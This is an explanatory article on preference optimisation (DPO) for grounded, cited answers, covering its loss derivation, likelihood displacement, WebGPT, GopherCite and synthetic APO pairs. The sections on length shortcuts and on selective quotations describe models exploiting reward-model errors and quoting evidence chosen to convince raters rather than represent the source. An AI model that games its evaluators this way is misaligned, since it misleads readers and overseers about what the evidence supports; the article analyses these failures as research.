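# Training language models to stay with supplied evidence: preference optimisation and what its data cost

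## Grounding, preference pairs and direct preference optimisation

In work on language models, grounding means making every claim in an answer follow from the evidence supplied with the question. That evidence may be search results, a patient's notes or the text of a statute. Models given such evidence still add claims it does not support, cite the wrong part of it, or answer when it does not contain the answer. Preference optimisation is one way to train models to avoid these faults. A developer takes two answers to the same question, marks the better-supported one, and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable relative to the other.

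An invented case shows what "better supported" means. Someone asks when the footbridge at Harwick reopened to pedestrians, and the model receives two passages with the question. Passage 1, a council notice, reads: "The footbridge closed on 3 March for work on its deck." Passage 2, from a local newspaper, reads: "Walkers have been back on the footbridge since 14 June; cyclists must wait for new barriers." The model might write any of these answers:

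- It reopened to pedestrians on 14 June (passage 2).
- It reopened to pedestrians on 14 June, once contractors had strengthened its steel cables.
- The passages do not give a reopening date.

The answer that points to passage 2 is grounded. The pointer is a citation, which shows the reader which passage supports the claim. The answer about steel cables reads just as well but is ungrounded, because neither passage mentions cables. The last answer is a refusal, meaning the model declines to answer. Refusal is correct when the evidence is insufficient, but it is unnecessary here because passage 2 gives the date.

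In most working systems, a search component finds passages relevant to the question and the model answers from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the search had missed the newspaper article, the refusal would have been right and the date unsupported, so judging an answer's grounding requires the evidence the model was given.

Support also differs from truth. If the newspaper misprinted the date and the bridge really reopened on 16 June, the cited answer is false but still grounded. The claim that contractors strengthened the cables would remain ungrounded even if it were true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) built this distinction into a test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A passage P supports a sentence s if an ordinary listener would agree to the statement "According to P, s". They deliberately avoid judging whether s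 is true, and leave the trustworthiness of the source to a separate check. The test allows inference. A passage that gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, even without stating his age. The boundary of acceptable inference can be hard to draw. For example, adding up the running times of three films to get the length of a trilogy also requires knowing that those films make up the trilogy.

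Applying such a test by hand is slow, so developers often use a verifier, a model that judges whether given evidence supports a claim. Google's FACTS benchmarks score answers this way. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Several judge models first disqualify answers that do not fulfil the request, so a model cannot score well by saying nothing useful. They then check whether the remaining answers stay within the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models of late 2025 on an updated version and on recalling facts from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score, 74.2%. Knowing more facts evidently does not make a model stick to a document. Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to 2.5 Pro, scored higher from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but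 lower on grounding (69.0%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding and only 30.7% from memory.

### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

The obvious way to teach grounded answering is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce a collection of good answers. Training reduces the SFT loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the good answer. The loss has no term for bad answers. The sentence about steel cables shares most of its words with the correct answer, so training on the correct answer can make both more likely.

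Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, observed this effect in OPT-350M, a small language model. They trained it on only the preferred replies from a public dataset of human preferences about chatbot answers, and tracked the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred replies. The two rose together, and some dispreferred replies ended up more probable than the preferred ones. Their remedy, also called ORPO, adds a small penalty on the dispreferred reply to the SFT loss.

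SFT does sometimes lower the probability of a bad answer. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples at a time and measured the probability of a range of other answers every 25 updates. Dispreferred answers became slightly more probable at first, then gradually less probable. The later decline happens partly because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so when the trained answer gains probability, others must lose it. But this pressure applies to every other answer alike and does not target the steel cables. Ren and Sutherland also found that SFT made the models more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another. They suggest that this explains some of the hallucinations that appear after fine-tuning, and it is plainly a fault in a model that should answer from the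 passages it is given.

A preference pair adds the information that SFT lacks by giving two answers to the same input, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the Harwick case, the cited answer could be marked chosen and the answer about cables rejected.

### From a preference to a loss

Developers first used such pairs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trained the language model to earn high rewards. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and colleagues called this procedure complex and often unstable, and proposed a simpler one in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts two models in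 memory during DPO, compared with four for classic RLHF.

In the derivation, let x be the question and its evidence, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y, and π₀(y | x) the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that developers usually take at the end of SFT. All logarithms are natural.

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each answer a numerical reward r(x, y) and assumes that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability

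P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Only the difference between the rewards matters; adding ten to both changes nothing.

RLHF then looks for the model that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, multiplied by a constant β (beta). This problem has an exact solution. Write q for the best model:

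q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is out of the question in practice. The way round this is to solve the same equation for the reward:

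r(x, y) = β log( q(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The reward has become a log-ratio, a measure of how much more or less probable the answer is than it was under the reference model. The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the question and not on the answer, so it is the same for y⁺ and y⁻ and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the model in training in place of q, and taking the negative logarithm of the preference probability, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

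loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin (the whole expression inside σ) are 0. The modelled preference is therefore 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

Suppose β = 0.1 and an update leaves the chosen answer with a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer with −3. The cited answer about Harwick is now about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the answer about cables is about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, which gives a modelled preference of σ(0.5) = 0.62 and a loss of −log 0.62 = 0.47. The pair's weight in the next gradient update is β times one minus the modelled preference. This weight has fallen from 0.05 at the start to 0.038, so a pair has less influence on training as the model separates its two answers better.

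In the objective behind DPO, a larger β means a stronger pull towards the reference model. In the loss, a model trained with β = 0.1 needs a gap of 5 between the log-ratios to reach a margin of 0.5, while one trained with β = 1 needs a gap of only 0.5. The push is stronger at first with β = 1 (0.5 against 0.05), but by the time the gap reaches 5 it has dropped to 0.007, compared with 0.038 for β = 0.1. A small β therefore lets training move the model far from its starting point.

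### How the chosen answer can lose probability

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −10 for the chosen answer and −15 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5, and the same loss of 0.47, as +2 and −3. In the first case the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less probable, but the two results are equally good as measured by the loss.

Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In their explanation, the update moves the model's internal state along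 the difference between the vectors that represent the chosen and rejected words. When the two words are alike, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining difference can point towards unrelated or even opposite words.

The effect can make a model worse at the behaviour it is being trained for. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often, using pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model was refusing on safety grounds, not for lack of evidence, but a grounding dataset that pairs one refusal with another could cause the same problem.

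Grounding pairs also seem exposed because they often consist of two nearly identical answers, one of which contains an extra claim. In Razin and colleagues' tests, however, the edit distance between two answers did not predict the fall, whereas a similarity score computed from the model's internal representations ranked groups of pairs correctly by the size of the fall. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. Making rejected answers by inserting unsupported claims also produces pairs with a longer rejected answer, although Razin and colleagues did not test such data.

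Adding more data does not by itself stop DPO from lowering the probability of chosen answers. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that DPO widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers more than fine-tuning on only the chosen answers did. But as they added prompts, the chosen answer's log-ratio fell, and the probability went to answers outside the dataset. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell on test data as well as on training examples.

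Longer training makes the problem worse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs, or passes through the data. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in every later epoch. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch and in 34.7% after four. In their theoretical analysis, they trace a cause to the DPO loss itself, which is the same whether the penalty for drift covers all possible answers or only those in the dataset. If it covers only those in the dataset, and some answer outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward, the optimal solution cuts every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% of its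 original probability. Real training need not reach that solution.

Ren and Sutherland traced much of the lost probability to whatever output the model already rated most likely. Pushing down an answer that is already improbable takes probability from almost everything else and concentrates it on the leading candidate, which they call the squeezing effect. In their experiments, the log-probability of the model's most likely continuation rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. That continuation is not necessarily a good answer, and if it comes from memory, squeezing could reinforce the behaviour a grounding dataset is supposed to remove. The effect is weaker when the rejected answer is one the model would plausibly write, which is a reason to take candidates from the model being trained rather than from another model.

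The most common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen answer's probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a length-adjusted form of DPO with such a term. The implicit reward (the log-ratio scaled by β) of chosen answers stayed almost unchanged, between −0.072 and +0.052, while that of rejected answers fell to −14.2. There was no matching run without the term, so the result does not show how much the term contributed. Razin and colleagues did compare training with and without an SFT term, and found that it prevented the drop in refusals. Discarding similar pairs raised refusals further, even though this kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most. Pipano and colleagues instead changed the loss so that β in effect rises for an answer as its probability falls. With that change, only 4.21% of the chosen summaries whose probability had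 started to fall kept falling, and the win rate was still 51.0% after four epochs.

A fall in the chosen answer's probability is often harmless, because the lost probability may move to equally good paraphrases. It matters more when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), in its review of earlier work, links the effect to worse results in mathematics and reasoning for this reason. Grounded answering is probably in between, since an answer about when something reopened can be phrased in many ways, but only one date is correct.

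### Length and other accidental lessons

The DPO loss does not compare an answer with the evidence. The passages enter only as part of x, the text on which the model conditions its probabilities, and the judgement about support enters only as the label marking which answer is chosen. The model will learn any difference between chosen and rejected answers that helps widen the gap, whether or not the difference concerns support.

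In the Harwick pair, the chosen answer has no unsupported claims, but it is also shorter than the rejected answer and has a citation that the rejected answer lacks. A model trained on this pair alone could learn any of these differences. If chosen answers are shorter throughout a dataset, the model can reduce its loss by writing less. Its answers will then contain fewer unsupported claims only because they contain fewer claims, and coverage (how much checkable information an answer holds) will fall. If every chosen answer has a citation and no rejected answer does, the model can learn to attach passage numbers without learning which passage supports each claim. If too many chosen answers are refusals, the model will decline questions it could answer.

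Xiao and colleagues describe length and style as known shortcuts of this kind in both RLHF and DPO. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, a separate survey with the same main title, list a group of DPO variants that deal with length bias. Changing the loss can help with length because length is easy to measure. Differences that nobody has noticed are harder to correct for, so much of the protection has to come from the pairs. If some rejected answers are short, some cite the wrong passage and some are refusals, the model has fewer easy ways to tell chosen answers from rejected ones.

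### The steps of making a pair

Producing preference data for grounding generally involves five steps, though projects differ in who or what carries out each one.

1. Prompt. Someone collects or writes the questions. Some of them should have no answer in the evidence, or the model will never see a case in which refusal is right.
2. Evidence. A search system or a person attaches the passages. A developer may also add irrelevant passages, or alter a passage so that it contradicts what the model learned in training.
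3. Candidate answers. One or more models write two or more answers to each prompt. Alternatively, a person or a model takes a good answer and spoils it, for example by inserting a claim about steel cables. Spoiling gives precise control over the fault, but the result may be an answer that the model in training would never have written.
4. Judgement. A person, a verifier or a fixed rule decides which answer the evidence supports better. Xiao and colleagues note that DPO is highly sensitive to errors here, because it has no separate reward model to smooth them out. With the labels on the Harwick pair reversed, the same formula would train the model to mention the cables.
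5. Filtering. The developer discards ties, doubtful judgements and pairs whose answers are too alike. The share of candidates or prompts that survives into the final dataset is the yield.

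## Human judgements of cited answers: WebGPT, GopherCite and a 2026 citation study

For OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), people compared pairs of cited answers and judged which was better. Both projects came before DPO, so each used these comparisons to train a separate reward model. Both systems found web pages through a commercial search engine and showed extracts beside the answer, so annotators could check it without researching the question themselves.

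### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote extracts. When it stopped browsing, it received the question and its extracts and wrote a paragraph-length answer with numbered references. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

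The project collected 6,209 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, and the model learned to imitate them through SFT. It also collected 21,548 comparisons, in which an annotator judged two answers to the same question, each with its own references.

In the full comparison procedure, the annotator read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well supported and relevant each claim was. After repeating this for the second answer, the annotator compared the two on several criteria and gave an overall verdict. Unsupported information came first among the criteria in the instructions, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, which is a looser standard than grounding.

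For most of the project, nine out of ten tasks required only the overall verdict, and only that verdict was used in training. Nakano and colleagues also tried having the reward model predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The reward model therefore learned a general preference in which support was one factor.

The researchers used about 16,000 comparisons to train the reward model and the rest for evaluation. They then used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n selection, which kept the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 answers without changing the language model. With the largest model (175 billion parameters), people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the SFT model in 68% of comparisons, against 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods brought little further benefit.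 Nakano and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts let the model visit more websites, while reinforcement learning makes its answers less varied and more easily exploits errors in the reward model. Their best system used selection alone, so it had to write 64 answers to every question.

Annotators preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers hired new annotators, gave them minimal instructions and removed the references, so the 69% is not evidence of better citation. Doubling the number of comparisons used to train the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8%.

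### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built GopherCite from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite gave a short claim followed by a page title and a word-for-word quotation. While the model was quoting, the software blocked any text that did not appear in the retrieved documents, so training could focus on choosing a quotation that supported the claim.

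For GopherCite, Gopher was shown a few examples and generated tens of thousands of candidate answers, and people picked out the good ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 5,151 of the selected answers in place of human-written demonstrations.

Raters saw a question and two candidate answers, each with its claim in one box and the page title and quotation in another. They marked whether each claim was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation alone was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the better candidate or declared a tie. If only one candidate passed both tests, they were instructed to prefer it. The preference therefore depended more on support than WebGPT's overall verdict did. But it did not measure grounding alone, because raters also had to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false.

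The researchers trained the reward model on 33,242 comparisons, of which 27,425 came from raters. They made the other 5,817 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which people had labelled claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Some of these pairs contained the same claim twice, once with a real supporting quotation and once with random sentences, so that the preference depended only on the evidence. When the researchers rated 50 of the constructed comparisons, they agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time.

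As in WebGPT, the reward model was used for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. The table gives the percentage of answers that most raters found both plausible and supported. The factual questions come from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches.

| Method | Short factual questions | ELI5 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
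| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Selection helped more than reinforcement learning did. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, and the margins of error were six to eight points, so the ranking of the two best-of-64 systems on factual questions is uncertain. Reference answers that human annotators had paired with Wikipedia evidence scored 83.5% on the factual questions.

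The system also replied "I don't know" when the reward model's score for the chosen answer fell below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, the share of plausible and supported answers rose from 80% to over 90% on factual questions, and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5. A threshold on the reward worked better than one on the probability the language model assigned to its own answer. The language model itself had not learned to refuse. The threshold filtered out low-scoring answers, whether the evidence was insufficient or the model had used good evidence badly.

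### The labour of judging support

An annotator can compare the tone, length and fluency of two answers by reading only the answers, but to judge whether the sources support a claim, they must also find the relevant part of the sources and check every element of the claim against it. In the Harwick case, they would have to find the date in the newspaper passage and notice that it applies to walkers, not cyclists.

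A WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes on average, and a demonstration about 15. At those rates, the comparisons took about 3,600 hours in total and the demonstrations another 1,550. Checking one answer is quicker: in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), 34 annotators audited four commercial search engines and spent about four minutes on each cited response. They found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

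Checking every citation can be too expensive when answers are long and cite many passages. In a 2024 evaluation at TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, entrants could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and each passage was typically 500–1,000 characters long. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had the budget to check only the first citation in each sentence, on 36 topics. This still took about 11,000 human judgements.

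Careful annotators also disagree. WebGPT's annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. They disagreed this often despite considerable quality control. Applicants went through a paid trial of several hours, the researchers checked their work by hand, and everyone completed about 100 comparisons that the researchers had also judged. Contractors earned an hourly wage instead of a fee per task, so they gained nothing by rushing. Of the 56 contractors, the five most productive supplied about half the data used to train the reward model.

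Menick and colleagues screened a larger group, giving 100 people 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated and keeping the 24 whose ratings matched the researchers' at least 85% of the time. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113, and all the human-rated training data came from this group. Before each new task, raters also had to get at least three of four easy examples right. For evaluation, the majority decided among three of these raters per answer, or among six raters when the researchers recruited from a wider crowd.

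In the TREC study, human judges and GPT-4o chose the same label (full, partial or no support) in 56% of cases. Agreement rose to 72% on a separate set of topics where the judges could see GPT-4o's label first, though seeing it may have influenced them. Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to reassess 537 sentence–passage pairs. This person agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 against 0.07). A single human label is therefore an unreliable standard for support, even when the annotator has read the source.

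Quick votes avoid much of this labour, but they can fail to reflect whether citations support the claims. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between answers from models with web search. Its statistical model gave irrelevant citations almost the same positive weight (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Liu and colleagues found that answers people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96). They suspect that engines that copied text from their sources cited accurately but often included irrelevant material.

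Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 votes by researchers on pairs of answers to scientific questions. Answers that cited a wider range of sources were slightly more likely to win (1.8 percentage points per standard deviation), while answers with more citations in total were less likely to win, by 3.5 points. In a smaller dataset of 169 votes, annotators also penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. These are correlations, and none of the features measures whether a source supports its claim. The annotators could open the sources, but Hou and colleagues point out that projects often leave the voting criteria vague and that even experts take shortcuts. They recommend explicit rubrics for citations and tools that show the key passages of a source.

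### Selective and unreliable quotations

An annotator who judges an answer by its quotations depends on what the model quotes. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that annotators will find convincing, even if these do not fairly represent the evidence. Menick and colleagues describe the same risk, giving the example of a study that looks persuasive to someone unaware that others failed to replicate it. Their raters and reward model were given the quotation without the rest of the page. If a quotation from the Harwick newspaper stopped after "14 June", it would omit the words about cyclists, and the claim that the footbridge had fully reopened would look well supported.

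The source may also be wrong. When asked whether a wish made after a dream would succeed, WebGPT drew on an unreliable website and answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". GopherCite said that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted the company's slogan as evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were both truthful and informative.

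Only the selective quotation is a failure of grounding, because the full passage would have shown that the claim was unsupported. Both teams suggest debate as a possible remedy for selective evidence, where a second model searches for evidence against the claim.

### When readers want a citation

Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, studied the narrower question of which statements people want to see cited. They took 6,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged for problems such as vagueness, jargon or unsourced medical claims, and sorted them into eight categories. They then formed 3,000 pairs of sentences from different categories and asked 402 annotators which sentence in each pair should have a citation. They repeated two items in each batch and discarded submissions with inconsistent answers. Removing pairs that contained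 broken sentences left 2,596 pairs.

People most often wanted citations for medical statements, choosing them over vague ones 75.9% of the time. They chose sentences containing numbers in 61.9% of comparisons, more often than any of the eleven language models tested. The models generally chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did, which Ando and Harada attribute to the models' training data. The models' overall agreement with people ranged from 50.0%, no better than chance, to 62.7%.

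They then trained five models with DPO on 1,206 pairs, using 100 more for validation and 1,288 for testing. Agreement with the human choices rose by a relative 5.76% on average, or about three percentage points if the models started near their agreement rates on the full dataset. Llama 1B gained the most, 11.8%, but it had started at chance, so this would take it only to about 56%. Mistral Large gained 9.7% and Llama 3B 9.1%, while Mistral Small and Llama 70B became slightly worse. Because only one person judged each pair, the data can't be used to estimate how often two people would agree, or how much room the models had to improve.

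This training set is small compared with WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons, but the task was also much easier to label. Ando and Harada showed annotators two sentences and no sources, so nobody had to check whether a passage supported a claim. A model could learn to cite a page after every medical statement, and its score on this test would be the same even if every page were irrelevant.

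## Automatic Preference Optimization: 95,263 synthetic pairs for citation

Automatic Preference Optimization (APO) creates preference pairs without human judges. A language model is instructed to write one sentence from evidence that supports it and another that makes a particular mistake, so it is known from the start which sentence is better. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* because labelling preference pairs by hand was slow and expensive.

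Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, went through two stages of training. The first, supervised fine-tuning on 6,330 curated examples, taught it to answer from numbered passages and cite them. More than half of these (3,508) came from Liu, Zhang and Liang's human audit of commercial search engines. Only the second stage, preference training, used no human labels.

### How the pairs are made

The second stage uses about 27,000 questions, most of them from public collections of chatbot instructions. For each question, the procedure runs as follows:

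1. A search component fetches passages from Wikipedia, and the model from the SFT stage writes an answer with citations.
2. A verifier judges whether each passage is relevant to the question and whether each citation supports its sentence. The verifier is a small version of Self-RAG, a model trained to grade retrieved passages and its own claims.
3. Sentences that cite only relevant passages go forward, along with the text that precedes them.
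4. The model writes a new version of the sentence from suitable passages. This is the chosen version.
5. The model writes a rejected version, either from passages that are irrelevant to the question or under an instruction to make an error.

If the citations supported the original sentence, it yields two pairs, one with each sort of rejected version. Otherwise it yields one pair, with an instructed error. The rejected sentences have four kinds of fault:

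- Irrelevance (69,825 sentences). The sentence follows its passages, but they do not help to answer the question.
- Fabrication (31,600). The prompt tells the model to ignore the evidence while staying relevant to the answer so far.
- Mistaken synthesis (42,821). The model mixes up the people, things and relationships in the passages.
- Omission (21,202). The model drops an important point. One example in the prompt lists the ingredients of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without the jelly.

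The last three counts add up to 95,623, which is also the number of chosen sentences. The 95,263 in the paper's abstract is probably the same number with two digits swapped. Including the irrelevant sentences brings the number of rejected sentences to 165,448, so the procedure should produce closer to 165,000 separate pairs.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about when the Vikings, an American football team, last played on Thanksgiving. One passage reports a 30–23 win over the Detroit Lions in 2017, and another mentions a December game against the Chicago Bears. With the wording tidied, one of the resulting pairs is:

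- Chosen: The Vikings last played on Thanksgiving in 2017, when they beat the Detroit Lions 30–23.
- Rejected: The Vikings last played on Thanksgiving in 2017, when they beat the Chicago Bears 30–23.

Only the opponent's name differs, so the model has to use the passages to tell the two apart. In other pairs, length is an easier clue. On average, fabricated sentences are 36% shorter than chosen ones and omissions 46% shorter, while mistaken syntheses are 22% longer. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which trains models to extract shared and conflicting information from pairs of narratives, controls length more tightly because the largest group of its rejected answers replaces correct items with wrong ones.

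APO does not check the new sentences the model writes. In the paper's diagram, a sentence marked as supported suggests that the Vikings first played on Thanksgiving in about 1978, against the Dallas Cowboys. The nearest passage supports only the claim that the Thanksgiving games have included one hosted by Dallas since 1978. A separate problem is that the omission pairs teach coverage rather than grounding, because a sandwich recipe without jelly is incomplete but contains no unsupported claim.

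### Scoring each sentence separately

Plain DPO compares whole answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it, so the log-ratio of the answer is the sum of its sentences' log-ratios. Let mᵢ be the margin for sentence i, meaning β times the gap between the log-ratios of its chosen and rejected versions. For an answer of n sentences, plain DPO has

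loss = −log σ( m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ )

The "progressive" objective that Li and colleagues propose treats each sentence as a pair of its own and averages the results:

loss = −(1/n) · ( log σ(m₁) + log σ(m₂) + … + log σ(mₙ) )

Suppose β = 0.1 and an answer has three sentences. The model has learned to separate the two versions of the first and second sentences, with a gap of 8 for each, but has drifted slightly towards the faulty version of the third, with a gap of −1. Plain DPO adds the gaps and multiplies by β, which gives a margin of 1.5 and a modelled preference of 0.82. The pair has little further influence on training, and the third sentence gets no more weight than the others. Under the progressive objective, the modelled preference is 0.69 for each of the first two sentences and 0.48 for the third, which therefore gets about 1.7 times the weight of each of the others.

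Training also returns to the 6,330 curated examples at fixed intervals and applies the ordinary SFT loss, to limit overfitting to the synthetic pairs. This resembles the SFT term that other researchers add to DPO, but it raises the probability of the curated answers and does not directly keep the probability of the chosen sentences from falling.

### Results

Li and colleagues tested APO on three sets of questions. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, StrategyQA has questions that require unstated reasoning steps, and ELI5 has the Reddit questions also used for WebGPT. A separate verifier scored the citations. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Correctness is accuracy for StrategyQA and, for ASQA and ELI5,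 the share of expected answers or claims that appear in the response.

| Method | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation F1 | StrategyQA correctness | StrategyQA citation F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 35.2 | 38.9 | 65.5 | 25.4 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| AGREE | 39.4 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 33.3 | 9.4 | 18.4 |
| Self-RAG | 31.7 | 70.8 | 62.1 | 33.8 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
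| APO, curated examples only | 36.6 | 63.5 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 13.0 | 18.2 |
| APO, both stages | 40.5 | 71.2 | 61.8 | 39.6 | 13.5 | 25.2 |

AGREE fine-tunes a model on automatically collected data and, when the model answers, has it look for more evidence for statements that lack support. Most of the baseline figures come from earlier papers.

Preference training raised citation F1 by eight points on average. On ASQA, APO's answers were correct much more often than Self-RAG's, but its citation F1 was only 0.4 points higher. On StrategyQA, APO was the least accurate of the seven methods compared. After generating an answer, APO gives any sentence without a citation the citations of the next sentence that has some, without checking that those citations support it. The ablations, which removed parts of the method one at a time, do not measure the effect of this step.

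On ASQA, removing the fabrication pairs lowered citation F1 from 71.2 to 67.3, and removing the omission pairs lowered it to 70.4. Removing the mistaken syntheses, the largest group of instructed errors, left citation F1 unchanged and lowered correctness by 0.3 points. Li and colleagues say that these pairs improved grounding under human evaluation, but they report no human comparison of models trained with and without them. Comparing whole answers instead of sentences lowered citation F1 to 67.1, so about half of the gain from preference training depended on comparing sentences. Three other preference losses scored within a point of the progressive loss on ASQA and slightly above it on ELI5.

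The curated examples mattered more than the synthetic pairs. With preference training alone, the model had a citation recall of 50.6 and a precision of 38.0 on ASQA, an F1 of about 43. Training on the 6,330 curated examples alone gave an F1 of 63.5.

It is less clear that the rejected sentences were necessary. Li and colleagues also continued SFT on only the chosen sentences. On ASQA, this lowered citation F1 to 61.4 and correctness to 29.0, so the preference pairs were clearly better there. But on ELI5, the same SFT reached a citation F1 of 32.5, well above APO's 25.2, although correctness fell from 13.5 to 10.6.

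The gains also depended on how the evidence was presented. When the models received short extracts from ten passages instead of five full passages, APO scored 54.5 on ASQA, and Meta's standard chat version of Llama 2 13B scored 54.6. In the same format, APO still led by seven points on ELI5.

### Are planted errors too easy to spot?

A model told to make a mistake may make different mistakes from the ones it makes unprompted. Li and colleagues reviewed 50 faulty ASQA answers from the trained model and classed 48.4% of the errors as fabrications. In one case, the model was asked when the Rams football team moved to St. Louis, and a passage broke off just before naming the opponent in the team's first home game there. The model named the Chicago Bears, whom none of the passages mentioned, and took the date from a passage about a different stadium. It made up the opponent to complete the cut-off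 text, without being told to ignore the evidence.

Work on summarisation had already shown how far artificial errors can differ from real ones. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) tested error detectors trained on artificially corrupted text. The detectors fitted the artificial data well, but on summaries from XSum, a collection of news articles, they did little better than always guessing the more common label.

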